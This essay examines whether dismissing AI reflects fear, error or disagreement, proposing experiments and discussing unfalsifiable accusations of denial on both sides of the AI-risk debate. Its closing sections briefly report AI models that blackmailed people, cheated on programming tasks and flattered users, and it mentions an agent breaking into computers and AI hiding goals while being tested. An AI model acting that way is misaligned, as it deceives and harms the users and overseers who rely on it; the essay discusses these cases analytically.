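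Many experiments can't show whether people reject a claim because it is unwelcome or because they have reason to doubt it. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) criticises two common designs for this. In one, researchers describe the same study to everybody but change whether its conclusion is welcome. In the other, they give everybody the same information but change which political party endorses it. Both changes can also affect what people have reason to believe. A surprising conclusion is a reason to doubt a study, just as a bathroom scale that shows half your usual weight is probably broken, and an endorsement from a party you trust is some evidence that a policy is good. James Druckman and Mary McGrath similarly argued in 2019 that people who reject a climate report may be trying to get the right answer but disagree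 about which sources are credible.

The criticism also applies to some of the evidence on AI. Hemesath and Tepe found that people who disliked AI misread statistics that favoured it, but people who have long thought AI works badly may check a table more carefully when it seems to show the opposite.

### What each account predicts

Researchers can run a better test by changing something that matters under one explanation but not the others. The table lists five such changes and how we should expect people who dismiss AI for each reason to respond.

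| What researchers do | Avoidance | Error | Hostility | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassure people that something can be done | Dismissal falls, mostly among frightened people | No change | No change, or more dismissal if they dislike the remedy | No change, or a slightly lower estimate of the danger |
| Pay for accurate answers | Little change | Little change, unless people can look things up | Dismissal falls if they were only expressing contempt | No change |
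| Show them a current system | They look for faults, or accept its abilities and dismiss the danger | Capability dismissal falls sharply | They look for faults | Change only if the system does something they didn't know about |
| Give them a message from their own group | Little change, if the message is just as frightening | Some change, if they rely on the group for facts | Dismissal falls sharply if loyalty was the reason | Change only if the message contains a new argument |
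| Offer upsetting information that they may decline | They decline more often the more upsetting it is | They accept | They accept if it makes AI companies look bad | They accept if it is new |

Reassuring people that something effective can be done about the danger is the most useful of these because the avoidance and disagreement accounts predict opposite results. An unbiased person should think disaster a little less likely, since people will probably act to prevent it. A frightened person should admit that disaster is more likely, because they no longer need to avoid the thought. Researchers could separate the two effects by asking how great the danger would be if nobody did anything about it.

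Paying people for correct answers is less useful. Nobody could be paid for correctly predicting extinction, so this only works for questions whose answers can be checked, such as how a system did on a test. It can show whether Owen believes what he says or is just being rude about AI. It is unlikely to reveal dread, since paying people more did little to reduce wishful thinking in Engelmann's experiments.

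The best way to test whether people dismiss AI because they don't know what it can do is to show them. If Owen watches a system write a working program and says "I had no idea", his dismissal probably came from not knowing. A grudging response is harder to interpret, because either fear or hostility could make him look for faults. Researchers could follow the demonstration with a question about danger. If he accepts what the system can do but at once becomes surer that it is harmless, he may have shifted from denying its abilities to denying its risks, though he may also have been reassured that the program did only what he asked.

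People often have good reason to believe their own group, which makes it hard to interpret their response to a message from it. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, which reports two large experiments on party cues (signals of where a political party stands), found that the cues had less influence on people who also received information about the policy. Getting people to think harder did not reduce the cues' influence. An experiment on AI should therefore give everyone the same facts about the system and change only who vouches for them. If people still follow their group, loyalty becomes a more plausible explanation than a lack of information.

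A test that offers people upsetting information also needs a comparison. Owen might decline an article about AI and unemployment just because it is long. Researchers could offer some people that article and others an equally long one, from the same magazine, about AI and weather forecasting. They should also ask for people's opinions before the offer, since people can avoid information without denying what it says. The investors who avoided their accounts still believed that the market was down.

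Researchers can also test the role of hostility by changing the tone of a conversation. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) reports that hostility weakens the effect of evidence on partisans. If two groups read the same evidence about AI, and only one also reads a sneer at "AI deniers", any difference between them must come from the sneer. A large difference would suggest that some people who seem unable to face the evidence are reacting to the hostility that accompanies it.

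### A test that prior beliefs can't affect

None of these experiments completely removes the problem of prior belief. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, solved it by giving people news from which an unbiased person would learn nothing. One of his questions was about crime in the United States. There were 54 murders and manslaughters per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and participants had to guess the figure for 2016. Republicans would presumably like it to be high and Democrats would like it to be low. The test then worked as follows:

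1. The participant gives her median estimate, the number that she thinks the truth is as likely to be above as below. Suppose she answers 60.
2. A computer picks one of two sources at random. "True News" is always right and "Fake News" is always wrong.
3. She gets a message from that source, either "greater than 60" or "less than 60", but doesn't find out which source it came from.
4. She estimates the chance that it came from True News, on a scale from 0 in 10 to 10 in 10.

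She thinks there is a 50% chance that the truth is above 60. True News sends "greater than 60" only when that is the case, so she should expect that message from True News half the time. Fake News sends it only when the truth is below 60, which she thinks is equally likely. Both sources are therefore equally likely to send the message, and it doesn't help her tell which one she got. If she thought there was a 50% chance of getting True News before she read the message, she should still think so afterwards. The same is true if the message is "less than 60".

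Her prior beliefs can't change this, because her median already reflects them. A woman who thinks crime soared under Obama might answer 90 instead of 60, and she would then get the message "greater than 90" or "less than 90". General distrust of the news can't explain a preference for one message either, since it should lower her trust in both equally.

Participants also had a reason to be honest, because each answer earned points towards a $10 bonus under a rule that rewards people for reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the source is True News gets 75 points for reporting 50%, whichever source it was. If she reports 90% instead, she gets 99 points if the source is True News and 19 if it is Fake News, so she can expect 59 on average.

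Thaler recruited Americans online in 2018 and analysed the answers of the 987 who passed his attention checks. On nine political topics, people who preferred one party rated messages favouring their side 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than messages favouring the other side. The standard error (a measure of how far the figure might be off by chance) was 0.6 points. The gap was clear on eight of the nine topics and larger among strong partisans. On neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, people trusted the messages less than those favouring their own side but more than those favouring the other. He published his predictions before repeating the study a year later, and the main results were the same.

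Thaler checked several innocent explanations for such a gap. Participants might not have understood what a median is, which could matter if they thought the truth might lie very far from their guess on one side. He therefore also asked for an upper and a lower bound. The guess fell exactly halfway between them about a third of the time, and the results in those cases were similar. Participants might also have used the ratings to show support for their party. Anyone doing that should have slanted their first guess too, and then had no reason to move it further. But when Thaler let half the participants guess again, they were more likely to follow a message if it suited their party.

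It is harder to rule out that people hadn't thought much about the question when they first answered. If thinking longer tends to bring to mind arguments for their own side, a message that makes them think longer might sincerely change their opinion. Thaler found that people spent about as long on unwelcome messages as on welcome ones, which is some evidence against this.

### Using the test on AI

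Researchers could test Owen this way by giving a current AI system 100 programming jobs that people normally do for pay and asking him how many it completed correctly. Suppose he answers 20. He then gets the message "higher than 20" or "lower than 20" from a source that may be always right or always wrong, and says whether he thinks the message is true. One answer would reveal little, because he gets only one message per question and might be in a doubtful mood. But if the denial explanation is right, then over many questions and many people, those who want AI to be weak should call "higher" false more often than "lower".

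The test works whether or not 20 is a good guess. If Owen picks a low number because he remembers a chatbot from 2023, as the error account says, he has no reason to distrust a message that the number is higher. If he wants AI to be bad at programming, he has a reason to distrust it. In Thaler's experiment, people trusted false messages on political topics 6 points more than true ones. The false messages told them they had erred in the opposite direction, so believing them meant moving further from the truth. People didn't trust false messages more on neutral topics. Someone who is only misinformed about AI should respond as people did on those topics and be willing to be corrected.

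The experiment would need its own neutral topics, and the latitude of the United States is probably too remote from AI to be the only one. Researchers could also ask how far a new electric car travelled on one charge. If Owen distrusts "higher" there too, he is suspicious of claims about technology in general, and we don't need dread or dislike of AI to explain his distrust.

The test can fail with people who dismiss AI most strongly. If Owen says that the system completed none of the 100 jobs, his answer can't be any lower. Researchers would have to choose tasks on which even he expects a middling score, such as translating business letters, or ask for quantities that have no obvious minimum.

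Extinction risk is harder to test this way because there is no correct answer to reveal. The closest substitute is a fact about what other people think, such as the mean probability of catastrophe in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Owen could guess that figure, then judge whether a message saying it was higher than his guess was true. If he called such messages false too often, he would be resisting the news that experts are worried. That is a step towards testing risk dismissal, but a person can accept that experts are worried and still think they are wrong.

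It also matters whether the bad news is about the participant. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (Thaler, 2020) reports the same kind of test with more than 1,500 people, on subjects such as infant mortality and how many children survive leukaemia. Participants showed no sign of a preference for good news, which they trusted 0.2 points less than bad news (standard error 0.7). The method did detect other biases. People trusted messages that suited their party 5.3 points more, and messages saying they had done well on the quiz 8.5 points more.

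This counts against the idea that people reject news simply because it is grim, since the participants didn't distort their beliefs even about children dying of cancer. But they were judging other people's misfortunes, and a defender of the avoidance account can fairly reply that AI threatens people's own lives and jobs. A test on AI should therefore include questions about threats to the participants themselves and threats to others. For example, a translator and a radiologist could each judge how well AI translates and how well it reads X-rays. If dread biases their judgments, each should be more biased about her own job.

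Real news also doesn't come from sources that are always right or always wrong. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, make this criticism and propose a test with more ordinary information. An unbiased person should reach the same conclusion whatever order she learns things in. So they gave people arguments about real ballot proposals and told them which party's politicians supported a proposal either before or after they read the arguments. If party loyalty distorts how people read the arguments, an endorsement should have more effect when it comes first. Endorsements strongly affected how people intended to vote, but they did not have more effect when they came first.

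The same method would suit AI. One group would read that a system might replace people in their line of work and then see the evidence of what it can do. Another group would get the same information in the reverse order. If dread distorts how people read evidence, the first group should rate the system as less capable. Order can also matter without dread, since people tend to remember what comes first and last, so the researchers would also need a version in which the consequence was pleasant.

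### Finding out which motive it is

If people distrust the message "higher" on AI questions, they have a motive for wanting AI to be weak. The result wouldn't show whether that motive is fear, dislike or a wish to fit in with their friends. Thaler could predict which way people would lean from the party they preferred, but people who fear AI and people who dislike it lean the same way.

Choosing the questions carefully might help. Researchers could ask in how many of 100 trials an AI agent broke into a computer it had no permission to enter. A man who hates AI companies might enjoy a high number, because it would embarrass them, while a frightened man would want a low one. But the hostile man could also resent the implied compliment to the machine. It is safer to change people's motives directly, by randomly giving each participant one of four texts before the questions begin:

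- a text on an unrelated subject;
- a text meant to relieve dread, for instance about a scheme that protects the income of workers whose jobs AI takes over;
- a text in which members of the participant's own group say that AI works well, without making it sound any less threatening;
- both the relieving text and the group text.

The outcome to watch is the gap in trust between "lower" and "higher".

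| What narrows the gap | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Only the relieving text | Dread |
| Only the group text | Group loyalty |
| Either text | Both motives, or two texts that each made people feel better |
| Neither text | Some other motive, such as plain dislike, or texts that had no effect on anyone |

Participants have to read the text before they give their estimates, so that the median already reflects any information the text contains about AI. An unbiased person will then still learn nothing from the messages. This avoids the objection that Tappin and colleagues raise, because the comparison remains valid even if the text changes what people know as well as what they want.

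The researchers would also have to check that the texts had their intended effects, by asking people afterwards how tense they felt and what they thought their friends believed. If the relieving text didn't make people less tense, the results wouldn't be evidence for or against the dread explanation.

For the group text, researchers need to know which group a person cares about. *Key Insight*, on the Cultural Cognition Project's website, says very few people define themselves by their politics, but that political outlook is still a decent guide to the groups they belong to. Political outlook is probably a poorer guide to opinions about AI, which don't differ much between the parties. For an illustrator, a message from other illustrators would be better than one from a politician.

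Wanting to argue a side may be another motive, unrelated to dread. In a second experiment, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned people to argue for or against a ballot proposal. When people learned their side only after reading the information, those assigned to argue in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposal than those assigned to argue against it. When they knew their side before reading, the difference was nearly 12%. People preparing to argue seem to read with that in mind. Owen made his remark in conversation, perhaps to somebody who had just told him that AI would change everything, so researchers should find out what he thinks before anyone starts a debate with him.

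### Measuring dread without asking about AI

Asking people how much AI frightens them doesn't identify the frightened ones, because the disagreement and avoidance accounts predict the same answer. A man who thinks AI is useless will say he isn't afraid of it, either because he never was, as the disagreement account holds, or because his disbelief has calmed him down, as the avoidance account holds.

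A better way is to measure something about people that predates their opinion of AI. Researchers could include a standard questionnaire about anxiety, or about how well people cope with uncertainty, in a survey on other subjects, then invite the respondents back a few weeks later for the experiment on AI. To measure fear of losing work, they could combine how exposed each person's job is to AI with how much that person would mind losing it.

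*The Fairest Test* proposes a test of motivated reasoning that could be more precise because it begins by asking each person what matters to them. Its author had repeatedly found that people's beliefs moved towards the evidence, but worried that the experiments had not touched on anything they cared about. Writing a separate argument for every participant was impractical until language models could do it. In an experiment on AI, a woman might write in the first session that she cares most about her daughter's future. In the second, she would read about what AI could mean for children, while others would read about something they had ranked near the bottom. If the avoidance account is right, participants like her should be more biased than the others.

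Fear can make people expect the worst, so anxious people might rate AI as more dangerous than calm people do even if their fear also makes them discount some of the evidence. Researchers should therefore compare how much anxious and calm people distrust unwelcome messages, not just how dangerous they think AI is.

Researchers could measure people's sweat or heart rate while they read about AI, without asking them anything. But anger also raises heart rate, so a strong reaction could mean either hostility or fear.

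### How many people it would take

Small experiments have caused trouble in this field before, as with the 45 people who read about global warming. Suppose researchers recruit people who flatly dismiss AI and give half of them the relieving text. They expect 60% of those who don't get it to repeat their flat dismissal afterwards, and want to be able to notice if the text brings this down to 50%. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

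n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With proportions of 0.5 and 0.6, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385 people per group. If 14% of the public flatly dismiss the risk, as in the Yahoo/YouGov poll, the researchers would have to screen about 5,500 people to find the 770 dismissers needed for the two groups.

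That would only show whether the text works. The avoidance account also predicts that the text works better on frightened people than on calm ones, and testing this means comparing its effect on each. Suppose the text lowers dismissal by ten points among the frightened and not at all among the calm. The comparison involves four groups, each adding its own uncertainty, so the calculation becomes 7.84 × 0.98 ÷ 0.01, or about 770 people per group. The study would need roughly 3,080 flat dismissers in total, which would mean screening some 22,000 people. If the difference were five points, each group would have to be four times as large.

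Thaler's method needs fewer people because everyone answers many questions and serves partly as their own comparison. With a sample like his, half of whom get the relieving text, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 3.4 points in the gap. This assumes that answers about AI vary roughly as much as his participants' answers about politics. They could detect a fall from 9 points to 5 but could easily miss one from 9 to 7.

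### Registering predictions, and how large an effect matters

A study like this, with five things to change, two kinds of dismissal and four possible fears (death, loss of superiority, loss of work and guilt), would allow 40 separate tests. Even if dread had no effect, researchers should expect about two tests to look significant by chance at the 5% level. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

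Registering the predictions before collecting data prevents researchers from choosing the best-looking result afterwards. The registration should name the fear, the people expected to have it, the questions participants will answer, and whom the researchers will exclude. If researchers predict that translators will dismiss AI translation, they can't later count professors' dismissal of AI poetry as confirmation. They can still look for patterns they didn't predict, as Little and Nunnari did, provided they label them as unpredicted. It would help if a supporter and a critic of the avoidance account wrote the registration together, because each would know which results the other might try to explain away.

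They should also agree in advance on how large an effect would matter, since a real effect of dread could be much too small to explain Owen. In Thaler's test, a person should give the message the same chance of being true as she gives the source of being right. Suppose someone starts at 50% and, because of a bias about as large as the one Thaler found, rates welcome messages at 54.5% and unwelcome ones at 45.5%. Each unwelcome message then divides her odds by 1.2. To get from a 10% chance of catastrophe to one in a thousand, which is still not "never", she would have to divide her odds by 111. That would take 26 unwelcome messages, with nothing raising her estimate in between.

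Twenty-six messages isn't many over several years of reading the news, so a small bias could add up. But most real news contains some information, which Thaler thinks limits how far people can fool themselves. His measure of bias explained 13% of the variation in how far people's guesses favoured one party. That is more than the 7% explained by age, education, income and other non-political characteristics combined, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

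Researchers can judge the size of the effect more simply by estimating how many flat dismissals would disappear without the dread. If relieving dread reduced the share of the public who give flat dismissals from 14% to 12%, it would account for about one in seven of them, and the rest would need another explanation. A survey of the general public would need around 4,430 people in each group to detect a change that small. Researchers should report the share who give the flattest answer as well as any average score.

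### What would count against the avoidance account

A failure to find an effect counts for little if the study was small. The researchers should be able to show that any effect of dread is probably smaller than the one they agreed would matter. With that condition, each of these results would be evidence against the avoidance account:

- People who dismiss AI trust "higher" as much as "lower". They may be badly wrong about what AI can do, but they aren't resisting the news.
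- The relieving text makes people feel calmer and leaves their dismissal unchanged.
- Frightened people are no more biased than calm ones, and translators are no more biased about translation than radiologists are.
- People are just as reluctant to believe in a harmless achievement, such as better weather forecasts, as in one that threatens them.
- A message from their own group ends the dismissal while leaving the prospect just as frightening.
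- Dismissers choose to read upsetting articles about AI as often as dull ones, and change their minds when they do.

Some of these results would weaken the avoidance account more than others. People could read upsetting articles to find fault with them, so the last result is strong evidence only if they also change their minds. The result for the relieving text would be the most damaging, because on the avoidance account people dismiss AI to feel better. If they still dismiss it once they feel better, they probably have another reason, unless the belief has become a habit. Researchers could check for habit by repeating the experiment with a new AI system that participants have never heard of and so have no opinion about yet.

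## When the charge of denial cannot be refuted

A researcher can say in advance which results would count against the avoidance account, but people who accuse each other of denial in conversation seldom do. Suppose Nina tells her brother Owen, "You only call it autocomplete because you can't bear to think about it." If he answers, "Maybe you're right," she takes that as an admission. If he says, "No, I asked it about my lease and it made up two laws," she says he is rationalising, which means inventing respectable reasons for a belief he holds for other reasons. If he snaps, "Oh, give it a rest," she calls him defensive. If he says pleasantly that he has thought about it and isn't worried, she calls that repression, because she thinks nobody could be so calm about it.

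Nina may be right about her brother. But she would have reached the same conclusion whatever he said, so she hasn't learned anything from his answer.

An angry answer from Owen can be evidence that he is in denial only if a calm one would make her less sure of it. Suppose she starts out 40% confident that he is in denial, and thinks that 60% of people in denial would get angry at the suggestion, compared with 30% of other people. The chance that he is in denial and gets angry is 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%, and the chance that he isn't and gets angry anyway is 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%. If he gets angry, her confidence should rise to 24 ÷ (24 + 18), or about 57%. If he stays calm, it should fall to 16 ÷ (16 + 42), or about 28%.

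Sigmund Freud discussed this complaint in his 1937 essay "Constructions in Analysis". He described a critic who accused analysts of playing "heads I win, tails you lose" by treating a patient's agreement with an interpretation as confirmation and disagreement as resistance. Freud replied that an analyst shouldn't take either answer at face value, and should wait for indirect signs such as new memories that fit the interpretation. That is a better rule than Nina's, although the analyst still decides which memories fit.

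A diagnosis with several stages makes it even easier to count a reply as confirmation. Bratton describes every stage of grief over AI as a response to the breakdown of old beliefs about human intelligence. If Nina applied the stages to Owen, she could count his anger as one stage, his gloom as another, and any eventual agreement with her as acceptance.

### Popper's objection and Grünbaum's reply

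The philosopher Karl Popper (1962) noticed this problem in the psychology of his youth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he volunteered for a while with deprived children in one of Alfred Adler's clinics. Adler traced much of human behaviour to feelings of inferiority. In 1919 Popper told him about a child whose case didn't seem to fit this theory. Adler easily explained it by inferiority, though he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that he supposed the new case made it thousand-and-one-fold.

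Popper suspected that Adler had interpreted every earlier case in the light of his own theory and then counted it as support for that theory. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who dies trying to save a child. A follower of Freud could say that the first man suffered from repression and that the second had redirected his impulses into something admirable. A follower of Adler could say that both men felt inferior and needed to prove their daring, one by committing a crime and the other by attempting a rescue. Popper could not think of any human behaviour that either theory would fail to explain.

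He had also heard Albert Einstein lecture in Vienna, and the contrast impressed him. Einstein's theory of gravity implied that starlight passing close to the Sun would bend by a particular amount. Astronomers photographed an eclipse in 1919 to check, and they could have found that it didn't. Popper called a theory falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. He thought Einstein's theory was falsifiable and the two psychological theories were not.

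Adolf Grünbaum, another philosopher, replied in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984) that Popper was wrong about Freud. Freud claimed, for example, that repressed homosexual desire was necessary for paranoia. If so, paranoia should become less common in societies that stop condemning homosexuality, which researchers could check. Freud also held that only the kind of insight psychoanalysis provides could permanently cure neurotic patients. But patients also recover after other treatments, or without any. Grünbaum concluded that Freud's claims were often testable and that important ones had failed.

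Freud sometimes said what would refute his theories. In 1915 he published the case of a woman who believed that a man was persecuting her. Under his theory, the persecutor had to be the same sex as the patient, and he admitted that the case seemed to contradict this. At a second interview, the woman told him about an older woman at her workplace, and Freud decided that this was the original persecutor. Grünbaum took the case as evidence that Freud recognised that his theory could be refuted. A less generous reader could say that Freud kept looking until he found something that fit his theory.

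It can be legitimate to rescue a theory by adding an assumption that other people can check. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers suggested that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they tried the same explanation and looked for a planet they called Vulcan, but it didn't exist.

Nina's charge is therefore irrefutable because of how she treats Owen's answers, and she could make the same charge in a form that he could refute. She could predict that if dread is behind his dismissal, he should soften once he feels less threatened. If he relaxes and still says "never", she has to give up the explanation or explain the failed prediction in a way that can be checked. She could reply "You weren't really relaxed" if she had agreed beforehand how to tell whether he was.

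### Explaining a mistake before finding one

Even if Nina did all this and showed that dread was behind Owen's opinion, she wouldn't have shown that he was wrong. Judging a claim by its origin and ignoring the evidence for it is known as the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him as he dozed and pictured a snake biting its own tail. The daydream was poor evidence for the structure, but he was right that benzene has a ring.

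The origin of a belief matters more when nothing else supports it. If Owen thinks it is three o'clock because he looked at a clock, and then learns that the clock has stopped, he no longer has a reason to think so, though it may still be three o'clock. Similarly, if Owen's opinion of AI comes from dread, other people have a good reason not to take his word for it, but they would still have to look at AI to find out what it can do.

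C. S. Lewis used the word "Bulverism" for the habit of explaining why someone is wrong before showing that he is wrong. He introduced it in an essay first published in 1941 and later expanded, and named it after an imaginary man, Ezekiel Bulver. When Bulver was five, he heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replied, "Oh you say that because you are a man," and Bulver concluded that he would never need to refute anybody.

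In Lewis's own example, a man adds up his accounts and concludes that he has a lot of money. A friend who suspects wishful thinking has to check the sum, because studying the man's psychology can't show whether it is right. The man's wishes matter only if the sum is wrong, and then it may be interesting to ask whether they led him astray.

In a passage that a reader quotes in the comments on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), Lewis treated a reason for a belief as a special kind of cause, and complained that the Bulverist allows himself reasons while leaving his opponent only causes. Nina does this if she thinks that she worries about AI because she read the arguments, while Owen scoffs because he is scared. Something also led her to read those arguments, perhaps a friend she admires, and Owen gave a reason when he mentioned his lease.

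Psychological explanations can be relevant once the arguments themselves have been assessed. Dangerous Idea's *Lewis's Famous Essay on Bulverism* (2010) discusses critics of Christianity who devoted three chapters to psychological explanations of belief. The post objects to starting with this material, but accepts that it becomes relevant if the arguments against Christianity are good and somebody asks how so many intelligent people could be mistaken. Similarly, once Nina has shown that AI can write working programs, it is reasonable to ask why an intelligent man keeps saying that it can't.

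Lewis's rule is harder to follow when the subject is extinction, because nobody can yet check who is right. If Nina had to wait for the answer, she could never say anything about Owen's motives. But she doesn't need to know what will happen to check whether he is more certain than the evidence allows. Researchers can also check whether he treats welcome and unwelcome news differently. Thaler's method comes close to revealing wishful thinking by studying a person's psychology, which Lewis thought was impossible. It detects bias whether or not the person's opinion is true, so finding bias doesn't show that the person is wrong.

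A psychological explanation of someone's opinion is therefore fair if it meets three conditions:

1. The accuser has shown, without appealing to motives, that the person has made a mistake. The mistake can be a false statement, a faulty inference or more certainty than the evidence supports.
2. The accuser says what the motive is and how it would produce this particular mistake.
3. The accuser says, before looking, what the person could do that would count against the explanation.

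Nina could meet the first condition, because Owen's "never" is more certain than anyone's evidence allows. But she has named a motive without explaining how it affects him, and she has ruled out every way he could prove her wrong.

### Is Rosenberg's diagnosis fair?

Louis Rosenberg's essay for Big Think, one of the places where he called scepticism about AI the first stage of grief, is strongest on the first condition. He describes a survey from late 2019 and early 2020 in which computer scientists gave a 75% chance that by 2033 AI would be able to write simple programs such as Quicksort, a standard list-sorting method taught to undergraduates. In 2025, Rosenberg reports, GPT-5 got a perfect score on the problems from the International Collegiate Programming Contest's World Finals and beat every human team, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI can't program.

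But Rosenberg is arguing against people who say that progress is ending, that AI's output is "slop" and that the boom is a bubble. The contest is some evidence against the first claim. It has little bearing on the second, because AI can be good at programming problems and still fill the internet with bad pictures. It has even less bearing on the third, because investors can lose fortunes on a technology that works, as British railway investors did in the 1840s. Rosenberg says that investment is high because AI will soon be part of every aspect of life, but that only explains what investors expect.

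He has a better argument about creativity. Some critics say that AI can't be creative because creativity requires an inner motive, and he answers that this defines creativity by how it feels to people and ignores the quality of what they make. He also says there is no proof that AI won't surpass people in creativity. That is true, but a sceptic doesn't need such proof to doubt that it will.

Rosenberg partly meets the second condition by naming a fear, the loss of "cognitive supremacy", and suggesting that people accept stories they want to hear. But he says he feels overwhelmed by AI too, and he hasn't concluded that it is a bubble. He would need to explain why the same fear leads other people to that conclusion.

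Rosenberg doesn't say what would count against his diagnosis. In the VentureBeat version, he complains about how often journalists write the word "slop" and asks, "Doth we protest too much?" The line adapts one from *Hamlet* about a character whose promises are too emphatic to be believable. If frequent objections are a sign of denial, a critic can't defend himself by objecting again. People who just think the pictures are ugly would also say so often, and Rosenberg gives no way to distinguish them from people who are afraid.

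In Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, lawyer Richard Stevens objects to Rosenberg's wording. Rosenberg starts with "denialism", which Stevens defines as rejecting established facts despite overwhelming proof, and then explains it as "denial", a reaction to discomfort. Rosenberg would need quotations from critics to support the first charge and evidence about their feelings to support the second.

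Stevens accepts that "denialism" would fit someone who said AI systems never improve, or that language models are fake and nobody uses them. He says most critics don't talk like this, and notes that Rosenberg names no one who does. Bender made the same complaint about unnamed "pundits" and "influencers". This is a serious omission because readers can't check whether anyone made the mistakes Rosenberg wants to explain, or what reasons those people gave.

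Stevens goes too far when he treats Rosenberg's essay as an accusation of mental disorder. In the VentureBeat version, Rosenberg calls denial a reasonable reaction to a disturbing prospect, and in both versions he sympathises with people who find the future hard to accept. But sympathy doesn't make a diagnosis more accurate, and a sympathetic diagnosis can be harder to answer than an insult.

Stevens could easily be accused of denial too. He is a fellow at a centre of the Discovery Institute, which is best known for promoting intelligent design, and the centre calls human exceptionalism an "enduring truth". Rosenberg could say that Stevens can't bear to lose this belief. That might be true, but Stevens's distinction between denial and denialism would still be correct.

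Mounk also writes about "AI denialism", but he describes particular articles and says which of their claims are wrong, so readers can check his criticisms. His argument is weaker when he compares a writer who has never used ChatGPT to a nineteenth-century priest who denounces the railways and is proud of never having taken a train. The comparison is funny, but it doesn't help readers judge her reasons for refusing.

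### The same charge against people who worry

People who doubt the danger have their own explanations of why others believe in it. A programmer with a good salary and interesting work may still want her life to matter on a grand scale, and AI risk gives her a chance to help save everyone who will ever live. Others may enjoy the status of having seen the danger first. Critics also compare the belief to religious prophecies of the end of the world, in which a few people understand what is coming and the rest go on with their ordinary lives.

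Some people who used to worry about AI say they were partly drawn in by a wish for significance. Their testimony is about as useful as Bengio's, though anyone who has changed their mind has a new view to defend.

Worry can also come from error. "Self-driving car" suggests a driver with intentions, whereas "pre-driven car" would suggest a machine following rules its manufacturer built in. Someone used to the first phrase may find it too easy to imagine AI turning against people. She may also hesitate to write down a very small probability, because a number with 30 zeros after the decimal point looks absurd, and choose one that is much too high.

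These explanations are easy to vary, which the physicist David Deutsch considers the mark of a bad explanation. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter mourns while her daughter Persephone is in the underworld. The story would explain winter equally well if Demeter were angry instead of grieving, or if she had lost a son. The tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to replace, because a substitute would also have to explain the length of the days and why Australia has summer during the European winter.

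"She worries about AI because it makes her feel important" is more like the myth. We could just as easily say that Owen dismisses AI because it makes him feel important to be the only person in the room who hasn't fallen for the hype. We could also replace AI with nuclear war or climate change. An explanation that works equally well for opposite opinions, on any subject, can't account for why this person holds this opinion.

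A critic can treat even the length of someone's argument as a symptom. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract the arguments about AI made by guests on Lex Fridman's long-form interview podcast. Pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. A hostile critic could say that pessimists need more premises because they are rationalising. If pessimists had used fewer, the same critic could have said that they barely bother to argue. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt they had to make a fuller case on this podcast.

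Their analysis explains much of the disagreement without making claims about motives. It compares Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks people exaggerate the danger, with Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects countermeasures to appear as they have for earlier technologies, while Yampolskiy compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine.

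Across the podcast, too, disputes about extinction were mainly about forecasts and what causes what. Some of the reconstructed arguments may be wrong, because the language models had to fill in at least one unstated premise for 76% of the conclusions, although two people checked a sample covering 30 speakers. As Koçak and colleagues point out, the reasons people give in public may also differ from the ones that persuaded them. LeCun and Yampolskiy could both have hidden motives, but nobody needs to assume that to understand why they disagree.

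### When the warning itself seems irrefutable

Critics have also objected that nothing could refute the case for worry. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs with AI. The book argues that current training methods will give advanced AIs goals very different from ours, and that these AIs will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

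Barnett and his co-founders point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this weak evidence, because companies train chatbots to seem friendly. Barnett and his co-founders reply that one could say something similar about anybody. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, but there is no reason to suspect a plot without specific evidence.

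The reply about friendly chatbots does resemble Nina's view that Owen's calm is repression. In both cases, good behaviour fails to reassure because it could be hiding something bad. But a chatbot's makers rewarded it for sounding friendly, which is a specific reason to discount its friendliness. The argument becomes irrefutable only if no other observation could count against it either, including how an AI behaves when it has no sign that anyone is testing it.

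Barnett and his co-founders are open to a similar complaint, because it is hard to see what they would accept as a sign of alien goals in AI. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases in which AI models blackmailed people, cheated on programming tasks and flattered users, and say that these fit their theory of alien goals. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is human behaviour. They also set aside the stranger things that chatbots do when users try to trick them, because future systems may not face such tricks.

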